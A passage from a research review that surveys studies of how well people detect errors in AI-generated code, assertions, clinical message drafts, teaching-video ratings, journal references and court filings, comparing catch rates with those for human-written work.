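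Lower trust did not clearly lead to closer reading. One survey participant wrote that an AI label made them "trust it less and view the information more critically". But among the 38 laboratory participants with usable gaze data, the label had no significant main effect on fixations, saccades or pupil size in the area containing the health text. Some follow-up comparisons found more fixations on the text when it was labelled as AI-generated. Sun, Ma and colleagues interpret the gaze data in one place as a sign that participants verified AI-labelled answers more, and in another as a sign that they engaged with them less. The results are too mixed to decide between these interpretations.

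The body-sensor results are also inconclusive. Heart-rate variability was higher when the label said AI, which usually goes with a calmer state. Skin temperature was higher too, which the researchers link to stress in one part of the paper and to low stress in another. Skin conductance did not differ significantly. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, so one or two positive results could be due to chance.

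Trust ratings also can't show whether people became better at judging the answers. Two researchers had screened GPT-4's answers against the professionals' and removed any they considered harmful or off topic, and they planted no errors. If the remaining answers were sound, a label that lowered trust made people more wary when there were no errors to catch.

### Why the same label has different effects

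The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Khojah and colleagues recorded how long people looked, Goulas and colleagues recorded how far they corrected a score, and Sun, Ma and colleagues mainly recorded trust. One of these can change without the others. For example, a teacher might study an algorithm's score for longer than a colleague's and still change it less, but Goulas and colleagues did not track the teachers' eyes. Only Tang and colleagues measured both looking and correction, and in their study the two rose together.

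The tasks also differed greatly. Code reviewers look for faults in something another author has made, and a label gives them a reason to expect some. The teachers were given a suggested score for someone else's work. A suggested score gives people a number to start from, and to overrule it they have to decide that the grader was wrong. If this difference explains the results, labels would help more on an AI's drafts than on its judgements, such as a risk score or a recommendation to reject an application. No experiment here compared the two directly.

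Beliefs about how AI fails probably matter more than general distrust. The developers who distrusted AI often expected logical errors and looked for them. Among the teachers who added comments with reservations about AI grading, about three in four raised moral or ethical concerns, such as whether an AI could take account of illness or a difficult home, and only one in four raised technical limits. A teacher with moral concerns might expect an algorithm to be strict but still trust it to count correct answers, so a harsh score would not look like a malfunction. This would explain why distrust did not help, but it is a guess that the experiment didn't test.

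Expertise in the subject doesn't explain the difference. Experienced practitioners and students with little professional experience both looked longer at code they believed was AI-generated, while teachers with decades of experience deferred to the algorithm. Familiarity with AI doesn't clearly explain it either. In Tang and colleagues' study, 20 of the 28 participants had never used Copilot, and the informed group still did better. In the Greek study, the effect was strongest among teachers who felt confident with technology.

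A label can also have no effect, even when people believe it. Gallegos and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans who read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The messages were just as persuasive with an AI label as with one naming a human expert. These readers were forming an opinion and had no errors to find, so the result is better evidence about whether labels encourage critical thinking in general than about whether they make reviewers more careful when correcting a draft.

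The code experiments also tested labels under favourable conditions. Khojah and colleagues' participants saw a few highlighted passages in an hour, surrounded by code they believed people had written. A team that uses AI to write most of its code would see the label nearly everywhere. The label would no longer single out the passages that need more attention, and reviewers might soon stop noticing it.

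## When people do check, at what point does the error get past them?

A label may make reviewers look at AI code for longer, but the extra time helps only if they spend it on the part that is wrong. The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how often reviewers fail to do this. The researchers followed each silent defect through the stages of checking and recorded the stage at which the participant missed it.

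### How the experiment worked

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each completed six different tasks with the coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. The order varied between participants.

Participants had to pass an automatic check before handing in a program. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions, so a pass did not guarantee that the program met every requirement. In the visible-failure task, the check failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the silent-defect task, the check passed. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs, question the agent or reopen the task description, but they did not have to.

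Smart glasses recorded gaze and first-person video, a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, and software logged every action. The researchers also classified the messages participants sent to the agent and the tests they wrote, to judge whether each check could have revealed the defect.

### Where the silent defects got through

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table follows the main route to a fix.

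| Stage | Cases that reached it | Cases that stopped just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent delivered a silent defect | 71 | |
| Participant did some check beyond the required one | 65 | 6 relied on the required check alone |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 tested for a different problem |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
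| Fixed it | 26 | 4 did not complete a repair |

Two more participants fixed the defect by other routes, at least one of them by reading the code and editing it directly.

In most of the 43 misses, participants had done some extra checking, but in 23 they hadn't checked for anything that the task made likely to go wrong. In 34 of the misses, they never produced any evidence of the defect. Only 62% of the cases with extra checking included a check relevant to the task. At each of the other stages, between 86% and 92% of cases went on to the next one, close to the 90% in the invented example at the start of this report.

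General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. One participant ran the available tests and assumed the program was right when they passed. Another asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. This can work, but the agent that made the mistake also chooses what to test. A participant who did better noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, although the task required the program to handle both. When they tried mixed-case input, the program failed.

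Whether a check counts as general or relevant is partly a matter of judgement. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. Silent reading is also hard to classify, because someone can study the right line of code and wrongly decide that it is fine without leaving a trace in the logs.

### Why more of the same checking would not have helped

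In the billing task, the faulty program ignored refunds, and participants could catch this only if they thought to test one, however many other tests they ran. For example, a $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge (invented amounts) total $40 in both the correct and the faulty program. With a $40 charge and a $40 refund, the correct program gives zero and the faulty one gives $40.

Each of the other defects also needed a particular kind of input to reveal it, and some were much harder to think of.

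| Task | What the agent's code did wrong | Input that reveals it | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | One tag in two letter cases | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
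| Equipment status | Kept a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | Readings out of time order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

Programming skill seems to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups are too small for their percentages to be precise. People who often delegate work to AI agents were not clearly better at finding the agents' mistakes.

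### What changed in the second round

The share of silent defects fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, but not because people checked more often. They made some extra check in 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second. The share of cases with a relevant check rose from 50% to 63%, and the share with revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, but neither rise was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks.

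The clearer change was in how participants interpreted the evidence. When they had produced evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Learning that an earlier program had failed, or practice, may have made them readier to treat a strange result as a fault in the code.

A visible failure during a round might also make people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

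The 9% is also too low for the simplest explanation, that people became more alert and the effect then wore off. In that case, the rate should have returned to about 39%, the share of silent defects fixed by participants who had not yet met a visible failure in the round. A correct task after a failure might make people more trusting than they were at the start, but six people who happened to struggle would produce the same figure. The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The two groups together fixed 13 of 35 defects (37%), but the overall rate given for defects after a visible failure is 40%, or 14 of 35. One more fix in the smaller group would double its rate to 18%.

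### Why gaze and confidence gave little warning

Participants' gaze did not differ consistently between the defects they fixed and those they missed. On average, they made fewer fixations per minute on the tasks where they fixed the defect (147 against 167), and their saccades were shorter (7.1 degrees against 8.4), but these averages mix differences between tasks with differences between people. Among the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the saccade differences were no longer significant, and the difference in fixations reversed, with about seven more per minute on the task where the participant succeeded.

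These rates cover whole tasks, so they can't show whether anyone looked at the faulty line. The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones either, but successful attempts took nearly twice as long as misses.

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed the defect, and it was high in 79% of the misses. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, after they had seen their earlier results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94, so their confidence was still not a much better guide. Less experienced programmers missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Their confidence may have come from the checks they had run, which had all passed.

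### Judging a statement about code by reading it

Some researchers have proposed that programmers could review short statements of what AI-written code must do, instead of all the code. One such statement is an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell good assertions from bad ones. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, short functions with assertions written by OpenAI models. Participants knew to treat each function as correct and had to decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

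Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions (the catch rate) and 26% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate), so they could tell the two kinds apart only to some extent. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

One function returns the items that two lists have in common, listing each one once. The incorrect assertion keeps duplicates from the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the assertion passes only for 1, 1 and so raises an error on a correct result. Only 10% of participants spotted this, while 92% accepted the correct assertion for the same function. The pattern reversed on another function, where participants recognised the incorrect assertion 82% of the time and accepted the correct one only 18% of the time. The tendency to accept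 assertions therefore holds on average but not for every function, and a correct assertion can also look wrong.

Participants took 123 seconds on average when they rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They only had to give a verdict, so repair work can't explain this difference, though it can partly explain the one in the agent study. With correct assertions, right and wrong verdicts took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds).

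Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. They often compared the assertion with the function's description, one condition at a time. This makes a missing condition easy to spot but helps less when every condition seems present and one is subtly wrong. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants judged an assertion incorrect, they worked through an example that would break it, 14 times to confirm a suspicion they already had. When nothing seemed wrong, they had less reason to look for such an example. They used intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included seven of the 11 wrong judgements.

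Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy in the main experiment. Participants did worse with an explanation that left out a condition than with an exact one, and they were more confident with the incomplete explanation than with none (4.25 against 3.99). Programming experience did not predict accuracy, though it did in the agent study. The two studies measured different skills, since participants in one had to find a revealing test while those in the other had to follow a compact piece of logic.

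### Accepting a wrong suggestion while typing

Programmers have to judge suggestions from code-completion tools much more quickly, because the tools suggest the next line while they are still typing. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, analysed data from 55 students in a first-year course who used such a tool to solve a Java problem. The students did not know that some of the suggestions were attention checks, deliberately wrong for what they were trying to do. A student who needed to add one to a counter might see a line that subtracted one. Students who accepted such a line unchanged failed the check.

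Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key failed more of the checks (rank correlation 0.73). Part of this link is automatic, because a student who accepts nearly every suggestion will accept nearly all the wrong ones, and a student who ignores them all will pass every check without reading any suggestions. Students who took longer to respond to suggestions tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and, with only 55 students, could be due to chance. These correlations don't measure how often students failed overall.

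The rate at which students failed the checks correlated only weakly (−0.17) with the number of tests their finished programs passed. Students who ran their code more often also tended to fail more checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students may have accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to test the logic. A student who accepts a bad line may still find the mistake soon afterwards by running the program.

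### Noticing an error and acting on it

To catch an error, a reviewer must first judge that something is wrong, then keep it out of the final result. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both steps in *EduPanel*. They asked 12 experts with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated the videos alone. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own ratings.

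The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse.

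Some of those misses may have been differences of opinion. The experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, and a single researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. However, the researchers left out planted errors where the experts had no clear consensus.

The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without revising their own. But an expert who rejects the AI's score usually has no reason to change their earlier rating, so keeping it is the right response to a planted error.

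The paper is less clear about how often the planted scores misled people. It reports that 17% of the revised ratings moved towards the planted score and away from the reference, which would be about 11 ratings. But it compares that 17% with the share of all ratings that were usefully revised. If the 17% is also a share of all ratings, about 53 moved the wrong way, which would be most of the revisions.

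When a reviewer notices an error and does nothing, the default determines whether the error gets through. In this experiment, the expert's own rating stood unless they changed it. When a lawyer reviews an AI-drafted motion or a doctor reviews an AI-drafted message, the AI's words go out unless the reviewer changes them, so a reviewer who has doubts but leaves the draft alone lets the error through.

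Four participants in the agent study recognised a silent defect but handed in a program that still had it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing outside programming in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in which 12 employees of a large technology firm used an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, but said "I'm just gonna trust it".

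Leaving an error alone can also be a reasonable choice. One participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and decided that five was probably good enough. A study that counts only the final result would record this as a failure of oversight, although the participant had noticed the error.

### How far the findings on code apply to prose

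People who check AI-written code rely heavily on running it, which they can't do with prose. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists describing how they judged code from AI tools mentioned running it in 52.8% of the accounts and reading it in 19.4%. The nearest equivalent for prose is looking a claim up, which many people say they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2025 in which about 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least sometimes, for example against other online sources.

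Prose can take more separate checks than a short program, because running a program can test many lines at once, while looking something up usually tests only one claim. If a lawyer confirms 39 of the 40 citations in a motion, the fortieth may still be invented. A reviewer who samples only a few claims therefore has to choose them well.

Silent defects are more like errors in prose than ordinary bugs are, because nothing draws attention to them. Code can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests capture only a narrow kind of correctness, and that when AI tools also write the tests, users have to check whether the tests match what they wanted. Passing tests reassured some participants in the agent study even though the tests had no bearing on the defect. A tidy layout or a list of real-looking references might give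 someone reading a report the same false reassurance.

People probably also make general checks when they review AI-generated text. Rereading a draft from the top, or asking the model whether it is sure, is much like rerunning the supplied example. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found some support for this in a later experiment, where 12 other employees judged answers the web agent had already produced. They often checked the parts where it was easy to tell right from wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Their confidence was again a poor guide to their accuracy. Some answers appeared in a new display that listed each requirement and marked whether the agent had met it. Participants who missed an error with this display were more confident than those who missed one with the old display (4.8 out of 7 against 3.6), though overall accuracy was about the same (77% and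 73%).

These percentages should not be expected to hold for prose. In the agent study, participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had evidence that revealed it, but much of that evidence was easy to read, such as a total of $40 that should have been zero. A source that supports only half of a sentence is harder to interpret. People reviewing prose may also know too little about the subject to notice that something needs checking. One of the biology videos in the teaching study placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched it alone, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

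The type of error matters too. In *One note in three* (2026), a panel, apparently of AI models, tried to confirm suspected errors in clinical notes written by AI. It confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. These figures don't show how often clinicians would spot such errors, and the rate for omissions may be lower simply because more of those suspicions were wrong. But a reviewer can check a dose against the transcript of the consultation, while deciding whether a missing symptom belonged in the note takes clinical judgement.

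## How often do professionals miss errors in AI drafts?

Doctors who answer patients from AI drafts have to correct wrong statements and notice missing information. In the United States, many patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website linked to the medical record. More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians reply, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The clinician can send the draft as it is, edit it or write a new reply.

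### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine, April 2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington took part in a simulation. Each worked through 18 patient messages with AI drafts, editing the drafts as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether each physician's edits had removed them.

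| Error in the draft | What a reviewer needed to notice it | Physicians who missed it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a medicine | Close reading | 13 to 15 |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance | 13 to 15 |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | A separate judgement of the patient's symptoms | 13 to 15 |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis dismissed as a stomach bug | A separate judgement of the child's symptoms | 15 |

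The range of 13 to 15 comes from epocrates. Medical Economics reports that only five physicians flagged the last error. Ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood, can kill a person with diabetes within days, so a parent who trusted that reply might have waited at home when the child needed hospital care.

The physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, so they caught about one in three. (The counts for the separate errors imply a slightly higher miss rate, of at least 67.5%.) One physician fixed all four faulty drafts. The experts who rated teaching videos and the programmers who judged assertions did somewhat better, with catch rates of 44% and 49%.

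Catching the four errors took different skills, yet about as many physicians missed each one. A misspelt medicine is visible on the page, but the draft about the child could seem fine to anyone who hadn't first thought about the symptoms. With only 20 physicians, a difference of one or two people can't show which error was hardest to catch.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, four to eight physicians per draft must have edited the draft and still left the error in. They account for roughly a third to a half of the misses.

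In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% found them trustworthy, 75% considered them safe to use and 70% considered them accurate. Only one of the 20 physicians had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a patient a reply containing an error.

No real patient was at risk in the simulation, and the physicians were not answering people they knew. They might catch more errors with a patient they remember and fewer with 60 messages waiting. The main outcome covers only the four faulty drafts, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The experiment also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show whether the AI drafts caused the missed errors. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it without a draft.

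### Drafts in working clinics

Doctors seem much more selective about AI drafts in clinics that have tried the tools. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 US studies, seven of which took place in live record systems. All seven used OpenAI's GPT-4 in Epic's record software. In the pilots that measured use, clinicians started from the draft for no more than about 20% of messages on average.

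English and colleagues found that 12% of 21,323 drafts were used, and Garcia and colleagues found a mean use rate of 20% among 162 clinicians. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, the rate was 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. Only 2.6% of the drafts in that pilot went out with little or no editing. If this is a share of all the drafts, not just those the clinicians used, then about 15% of the used drafts went out nearly as written, which is still well below the 35 to 45% in the simulation.

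Later research has found similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also reports low use of the drafts in real-world pilots. A Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," said Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

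The gap between the simulation and the clinics probably arises partly because clinicians answering real messages can ignore a poor draft and write a short reply themselves. Biro and colleagues instead asked physicians to review and edit a set of drafts, most of them sound. Clinicians also seem to choose drafts with some care. In a small comparison by Hong and colleagues, their decisions to use a draft correlated strongly with computed measures of its quality.

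Ignoring drafts limits the harm they can do. In another study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. As a rough illustration, if 70 of every 1,000 drafts were dangerous, and clinicians used 20% of drafts regardless of quality and missed two-thirds of the dangerous ones they used, about nine dangerous replies would reach patients. If clinicians used every draft and checked no better, about 47 would. Low use may therefore protect patients more than careful reading does, but this protection would shrink as drafts became good enough for clinicians to use routinely.

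### Why an edited draft can still be wrong

Clinicians edit AI drafts for many reasons, so frequent editing doesn't necessarily mean they are catching errors. In Garcia and colleagues' pilot, clinicians complained about the drafts' tone and relevance as well as their accuracy. In a pilot by Tai-Seale and colleagues, some physicians thought the drafts were too nice and too likely to suggest a visit.

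The usual measure of editing doesn't show whether a clinician corrected a medical error or only changed the tone. Afshar and colleagues used the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of edits needed to turn the draft into the final reply, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character or swaps two neighbouring ones. Correcting "50 mg" to "5 mg" prevents a tenfold overdose but gives a distance of 1, while deleting "I hope you are feeling better soon." gives a distance of 35.

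Some edits change the substance of a draft. In Tai-Seale and colleagues' examples, physicians kept the polite phrases and rewrote the content around them. Once they had the drafts, these physicians also spent significantly longer reading messages, took about as long to reply as before, and sent longer replies. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, but their averages include the large majority of messages for which clinicians did not use the draft, so extra reading time on the rest might not show up.

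Even people who edit a draft substantially tend to start from what it contains. In Chen and colleagues' study, physicians' AI-assisted replies were longer than those they wrote alone and more like one another, so much of the drafts' content must have survived. If a draft omits a warning, the warning can easily still be missing after several rounds of rewording. To measure how well clinicians check drafts in live use, researchers would have to judge the medical content of the replies sent to patients and trace any errors back to the drafts. The pilots mostly measured use, editing, time and clinicians' opinions.

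### When people make good work worse

A reviewer can also make a correct draft worse. Some evidence comes from a trial at Yale, although its participants were producing work with a chatbot rather than reviewing finished drafts. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report on financial expansion or evaluating vendors' contracts. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experts with more than five years in the field graded the results out of 7.

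For the tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali also collected the models' own answers and had them graded by the same rubric.

| Who did the task | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| People with any of the models | 4.34 |
| Weaker models alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | About 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | About 4.3 |

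A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a rise of about half a point in the grade for its own answers. Grades for people using the models showed no such trend (*p* ≈ 0.85) and stayed at about 4.35. People improved somewhat on a weak model's work but scored well below a strong model working alone. Merali concludes that they actively degraded the best output, pulling it back towards their own level.

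The study's design does not fully support that interpretation. Participants wrote their own prompts, so some may never have obtained the strong answer the model gave when it worked alone. Others may have used only part of what they got, since participants rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5 on average. Nobody counted the correct passages that people made worse. Each model also had fewer than about 45 participants on average, so the flat line is uncertain.

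The pay structure doesn't explain much of the loss. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so they earned nothing extra by improving a 5 to a 6. But the average grade was 4.35, so many missed the bonus, and with the strongest models some of them would probably have earned it by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

Other experts have improved on good drafts. In a study by Tailor and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues' review also covers, retina specialists answered 21 questions of the kind patients ask. Replies that combined a specialist's work with GPT-4's scored higher for overall quality than replies from specialists or AI models alone. The specialists may have had knowledge of retinas that GPT-4's answers lacked, whereas Merali's strongest models produced better reports than his participants could. If so, reviewers improve a draft when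 they can do better than the model on the point in question, which becomes less likely as models improve.

Whether reviewers fix more drafts than they spoil also depends on how many drafts are faulty. Reviewing gives better results than approving every draft only if they do. In the physicians' simulation, four of the 18 drafts were faulty and the catch rate was about one-third, so physicians would have to spoil fewer than about 9.5% of the sound drafts. If only 7% of drafts were faulty, the limit would be about 2.5% at the same catch rate. A missed error usually does more harm than a spoiled draft, so in practice reviewing can be worthwhile even above these limits.

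### Fabricated references in medical journals

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues tried to count the errors that reach the public in the references of medical papers, a number that experiments with 20 doctors can't show. They published the audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026, and beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces much of it.

The team checked references in nearly 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Their software looked up each reference that had a PubMed number, which identifies an entry in the main index of biomedical research, and compared that entry with the citation. Where the two didn't match, filters removed formatting faults and a language model screened out harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles. The software then searched four large databases for the cited work. If none had it, the team classed the reference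 as fabricated.

One study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one in every 24,000 references checked was fabricated, and about one in every 880 papers contained at least one. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes this as a twelvefold increase, but the shares of affected papers imply about a tenfold increase. The larger figure seems to be based on the number of fabricated references, which reached 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, and some papers contain more than one.

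Each of these references got past the authors and then the journal's reviewers and editors. The totals could be too high or too low. Three people checked a sample of 500 entries and found the software right 91% of the time, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are not fabrications. But the team did not measure how many fabrications the software missed, and excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. An invented reference may well have no number, so the true total could be considerably higher.

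AI may not have written all of them. Practical Neurology notes that the audit could not determine the cause. Other possible causes include paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading, so AI is a likely cause of much of the increase. But 2023 is a poor pre-AI baseline, because ChatGPT was already available.

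The audit includes the number of papers published, so it can show how common fabricated references are in print. Calculating a catch rate would also require the number of invented references that authors and editors deleted before publication, which the software could not detect. If twice as many authors drafted their reference lists with AI and everyone checked as well as before, the published total would still go up.

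### Invented cases in court

Court filings are even harder to interpret because nobody has searched them all in this way. The best-known count is legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database, which has grown fast.

| Date | Cases worldwide | Cases in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | |
| Start of June 2026 | | 1,058 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |

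The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the May figure from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the June figure from UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) and the October figures from Vaquill, a vendor's blog. The total tripled in less than ten months, but during 2026 the list grew steadily, by about five cases a day both before and after mid-May.

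About 60% of the US cases up to June involved people representing themselves, and the other 420 or so involved lawyers. Some of those lawyers cited fake cases again after a warning. In June 2026 Masnick reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, had cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

The numbers also depend on who is counting. In early June, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings about suspect citations on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, but he makes some exceptions where AI use remained unconfirmed. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts both suspected and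 confirmed cases.

A Nebraska appeal shows how a doubtful case gets into such a list. On 4 December 2026 the state's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough, could not explain where the cases had come from, and said that no generative AI had written that section. Her denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, but the court did not determine where the citations came from. Another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

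Even a perfectly accurate list would not give a catch rate. Suppose lawyers produce *N* drafts with invented citations, catch a share *c* of them before filing, and courts expose a share *d* of the rest:

cases on the list = *N* × (1 − *c*) × *d*

Only the number of exposed cases is known. A list of 400 cases could come from careless lawyers who caught 20% of 1,000 faulty drafts, with half of the remaining 800 exposed. It could also come from very careful lawyers who caught 99% of 100,000 faulty drafts, with 40% of the remaining 1,000 exposed.

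### How often people miss errors in human-written work

People who check human-written work also miss many errors. In two experiments at the BMJ, a medical journal, peer reviewers (the outside experts who judge a paper before publication) missed more than two-thirds of the planted flaws on average. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) enrolled 607 reviewers and sent them papers with nine major errors of method planted in each. On the first paper, the reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine. In an earlier experiment, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper, and the 221 reviewers who responded mentioned two on average.

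People do better when finding errors is their whole task. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), students working alone inspected a spreadsheet line by line for planted errors and found 63% of them.

| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Average share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians | AI-drafted replies to patients | 67% |
| BMJ reviewers, 2008 | A research paper with nine major errors | 71% |
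| BMJ reviewers, 1998 | A research paper with eight weaknesses | About 75% |
| Students working alone | A spreadsheet | 37% |

The physicians' result is therefore within the normal range for expert review, and it is not good evidence that AI text is unusually hard to check. It is also not evidence that AI text is as easy to check as human text, because finding a biased method of assigning patients to treatments takes more analysis than finding a typing error in the name of a medicine. Peer reviewers may also leave out errors they noticed, particularly once they have found one serious enough to reject the paper, which would make their miss rate look worse than it is.

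A fair comparison would show similar reviewers the same errors and change only the supposed author. The experiment with Greek teachers did this with a wrong grade, and most of the failure to correct it remained when teachers thought the grade came from a colleague. Nobody has done this with the four faulty messages, for example by telling half the physicians that a nurse had written the drafts.

For patient messages, it may be more useful to compare AI drafts with what doctors would have written unaided. The drafts mostly replace replies that doctors used to write themselves, usually with no second reader. In Tailor and colleagues' study, GPT-4's answers did about as well as the retina specialists' own on measures of safety. If that held for other kinds of message, patients might be no worse off with an AI draft that the doctor had barely checked.

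The number of errors that get through also depends on how much text there is to review. If a firm's AI drafts each contain half as many errors as its old drafts, but the firm produces four times as many, reviewers with the same catch rate will miss twice as many errors as before.

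## Why do people miss errors they could have found?

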